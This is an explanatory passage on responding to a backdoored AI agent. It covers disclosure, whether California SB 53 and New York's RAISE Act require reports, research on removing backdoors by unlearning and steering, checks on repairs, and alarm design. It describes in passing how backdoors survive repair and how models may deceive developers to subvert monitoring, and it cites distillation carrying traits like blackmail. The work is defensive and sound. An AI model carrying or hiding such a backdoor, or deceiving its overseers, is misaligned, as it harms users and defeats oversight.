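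The publisher needs the payload, the replay results and the hash of the weights to check its other models and warn other users. Someone at the publisher may have planted the backdoor, so the company should also keep its own copy of the evidence and inform the site that hosts the model.

Publishing the trigger would let other users test their copies, but it would also let anyone activate the backdoor in systems that still run the model. The company could publish the hash and a warning first, then the trigger once users have had time to switch.

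### Whether California and New York require a report

Two American state laws require developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents". They are California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the New York law's final amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

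Both laws place the duty to report on frontier developers, who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The company in the example only downloaded its model, so neither law appears to require a report from it. A company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model might need legal advice, because computing from the original training run counts toward that threshold.

Even for a frontier developer, most activations would fall outside the definition, which has the same four parts in both laws.

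| Critical safety incident | Whether a backdoor activation would qualify |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury | Only if someone tampered with the weights and a person came to physical harm |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage, through specified conduct such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight |
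| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | Possibly, but neither law defines loss of control |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | Possibly, if the developer is the one deceived; hiding an upload from a customer would not be enough |

The exfiltration attempt in the example meets none of these. A backdoor that fired at 2,000 companies and cost each of them $600,000 would cause $1.2 billion of damage, but it is unclear whether a regulator would count that as property damage from a single incident. The threshold for bodily injury is much lower. A backdoored frontier model that caused one injury at a hospital could qualify if someone had tampered with its weights. It is less clear whether a backdoor from poisoned data would count as an unauthorised modification.

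California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York gives them 72 hours after they determine that an incident has occurred or have enough facts to reasonably believe that one has, so a customer's replay results could start the 72-hour period. Both laws allow only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

In New York, a large frontier developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The developer must still meet any duties it has under other laws.

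Both states must give the public a way to report critical safety incidents. California encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models too. Without these reports, regulators will hear little about the most likely activations, which involve stolen keys or flawed code and injure nobody.

### Repairing the model

A company that downloaded a model can usually replace it more easily than repair it. Repair matters more to the model's publisher, or to a company that has spent heavily on fine-tuning it.

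If the company knows the trigger, it can train the model on triggered inputs paired with normal responses, which is called unlearning. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried it on tool-calling agents built on Qwen3-8B, with payloads such as deleting files and transferring money. Unlearning a known backdoor stopped it completely in 37 of 40 runs and left an attack success rate of 1–2% in the other three.

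The attacker may have planted more than one backdoor. Huang and colleagues put two to four backdoors in the same model and unlearned one whose trigger they knew, as the company would after its replay. They checked each of the others separately, and in 52 of 60 checks its attack success rate had fallen below 5%. On these figures, about one in eight additional backdoors would survive the repair.

#### Plant a known backdoor, then remove it

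A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can plant a second backdoor, then train the model to unlearn it, to try to remove the attacker's backdoor as well. In 115 experiments on models with one original backdoor, planting the second erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In 19 experiments, the original trigger still worked but set off the new payload. Unlearning the planted backdoor then removed almost all the original backdoors that remained. On models with several original backdoors, the full procedure succeeded in 19 of 21 checks.

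Traces of the trigger remained in the middle layers of a repaired model that behaved normally. Their significance is unclear because similar traces had appeared in the backdoored model when the trigger was absent. One form of unlearning taught the model to announce the trigger and then refuse the malicious action, so recognition of the trigger stayed at 100% by design. Nobody has shown that a repaired model's remaining traces would let a backdoor return after further training.

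The backdoors in these tests may also have been unusually easy to remove. Each made the model write a phrase such as "Trigger subnet detected!" before acting, which a real attacker would leave out. Backdoors with the same kind of trigger used the same phrase, which may have helped the repair of one work on others.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, present a related method called Locphylax, which works in two stages:

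1. The defender plants two backdoors with harmless responses. An extra term in the training pulls the final-layer hidden states for the two triggers together. The attacker's trigger tends to join the same cluster and produce the same harmless response.
2. The defender trains the model to give normal answers to the planted triggers, which also corrects its response to the attacker's.

The method needs the weights and clean training data, but no knowledge of the attacker's trigger or payload. The table shows attack success on film-review classification, averaged over three kinds of trigger.

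| Repair | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | 41% | 90% | 90% |
| Fine-Mixing, which blends in clean weights | 19% | 27% | 9% |
| Locphylax | 6% | 3% | 4% |

Accuracy on clean reviews hardly changed. Lin and colleagues report an overall attack success rate of 4.41% across several benchmarks, but that figure equals the average of the three Locphylax results in this table, which all come from one task. In their worked example, the payload only added "Aha" to the start of an answer, which is much less harmful than a malicious tool call.

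A rate of 4.41% would also be too high for the company's agent. If the agent encounters the trigger once a day and each activation is independent, the chance of at least one payload in 30 days is about 74%.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly that removing one backdoor can leave others in place. The researchers planted backdoors of eight kinds in six models, then unlearned one at a time using about 84 million tokens of text. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Clean text alone did not have this effect. But two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", survived almost intact when the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds.

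Bouger and colleagues suggest that a repair for one backdoor also works on another when removing them requires similar changes inside the model. If so, a defender who doesn't know the attacker's payload cannot tell whether a planted backdoor is similar enough to the attacker's. A fixed malicious command may resemble the fixed sentences more than the change of language, although Huang and colleagues' results on tool calls are more encouraging.

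#### Steer the model away from the payload

Steering adds a chosen list of numbers, called a direction, to a model's hidden states as it runs, leaving the weights unchanged. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors this way in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, which people have altered to stop them refusing requests. Hugging Face hosts more than 9,000 models with that word in their names. Their weights all differ from those of the original models, so comparing the two sets would not isolate a backdoor.

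A probe that can detect a backdoor's activity does not necessarily provide a way to stop it. Harabor and colleagues built one direction from the six questions in Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, but it worked no better than random directions. No single adjustment switched off the backdoor across a model family without breaking the models.

A direction built from the trigger worked better. Harabor and colleagues point out that a user normally wouldn't know the trigger, but a company whose replay succeeded would. Earlier, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues made about 80% of triggered responses safe by using steering based on a known backdoor. That could reduce harm for a few days while a company moves to another model, but about one triggered response in five would still be unsafe.

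#### Check that the repair worked

Attack success rate can make a repair look better than it is. For example, if a backdoor makes a model refuse requests and the test searches for one exact refusal, a model that still refuses in other words counts as repaired. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* describes a repair on Llama-2-7B-Chat whose apparent success fell from 95% to 46% under a different measure. For an agent, the company should check whether the harmful action happens by any route, not only whether the original command appears.

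The repair may also damage the model. Harabor and colleagues warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the harm that steering does to written answers, so the company should rerun its ordinary coding tasks.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and found that most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. They did not test backdoor removal, but a repair might hide a backdoor in the same way, so a company should repeat its trigger tests whenever it fine-tunes a repaired model.

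### How the response itself can fail

Engineers may stop reading alarms if most of them are false. The safest default is to keep a held call on hold until someone releases it. If nobody answers within 15 minutes, the software can alert a second person, and after an hour it can stop every session that uses the model. The company can also set off a realistic test alarm at a random time each month and record how long the response takes.

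Automatic shutdowns can be used for sabotage. Suppose an agent reads bug reports that anyone can file, and one alarm stops every session. An outsider could then halt the company's work by pasting attack code into a report, even if the model has no backdoor.

The company can avoid this by requiring better evidence for more disruptive steps. Stopping every session is worthwhile when

chance the alarm is real × harm from waiting > cost of stopping

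Suppose waiting for a second check could allow $500,000 of harm, and stopping every session costs $3,000. If 0.3% of alarms are real, as in the earlier example, waiting has an expected cost of $1,500, so the company should freeze only the affected session. If a second check raises the chance to one in three, the expected cost of waiting longer is about $167,000, so the company should stop every session. It should also quarantine the bug report so that the same text can't cause another alarm.

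A saboteur might also want the company to switch to its fallback model, if that model has weaker monitoring or its own backdoor. The company therefore needs to set up the same monitors on the fallback before an emergency and calibrate them on the fallback's own clean runs.

The replacement may have the same backdoor if both models come from one poisoned release. The company should check which models the replacement was built from and run the captured prompt through it several times. Running the prompt through each saved version of the withdrawn model also helps, because the earliest version that produces the payload shows when the backdoor was introduced.

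A model's ancestry includes any model whose answers it was trained on, a practice known as distillation. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda) describes how a model trained this way can inherit its teacher's unwanted traits, even after developers filter out examples that obviously show them. The paper's examples include political censorship and blackmail, so they do not show that every backdoor would pass to a new model. But a replacement distilled from the withdrawn model is a poor choice when an unrelated one is available.

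If the captured prompt has no effect on the replacement, the company has ruled out only that trigger. Scanning can't rule out others either. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of detection techniques and found that some could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. The company should therefore start the replacement on low-risk work and add permissions gradually.
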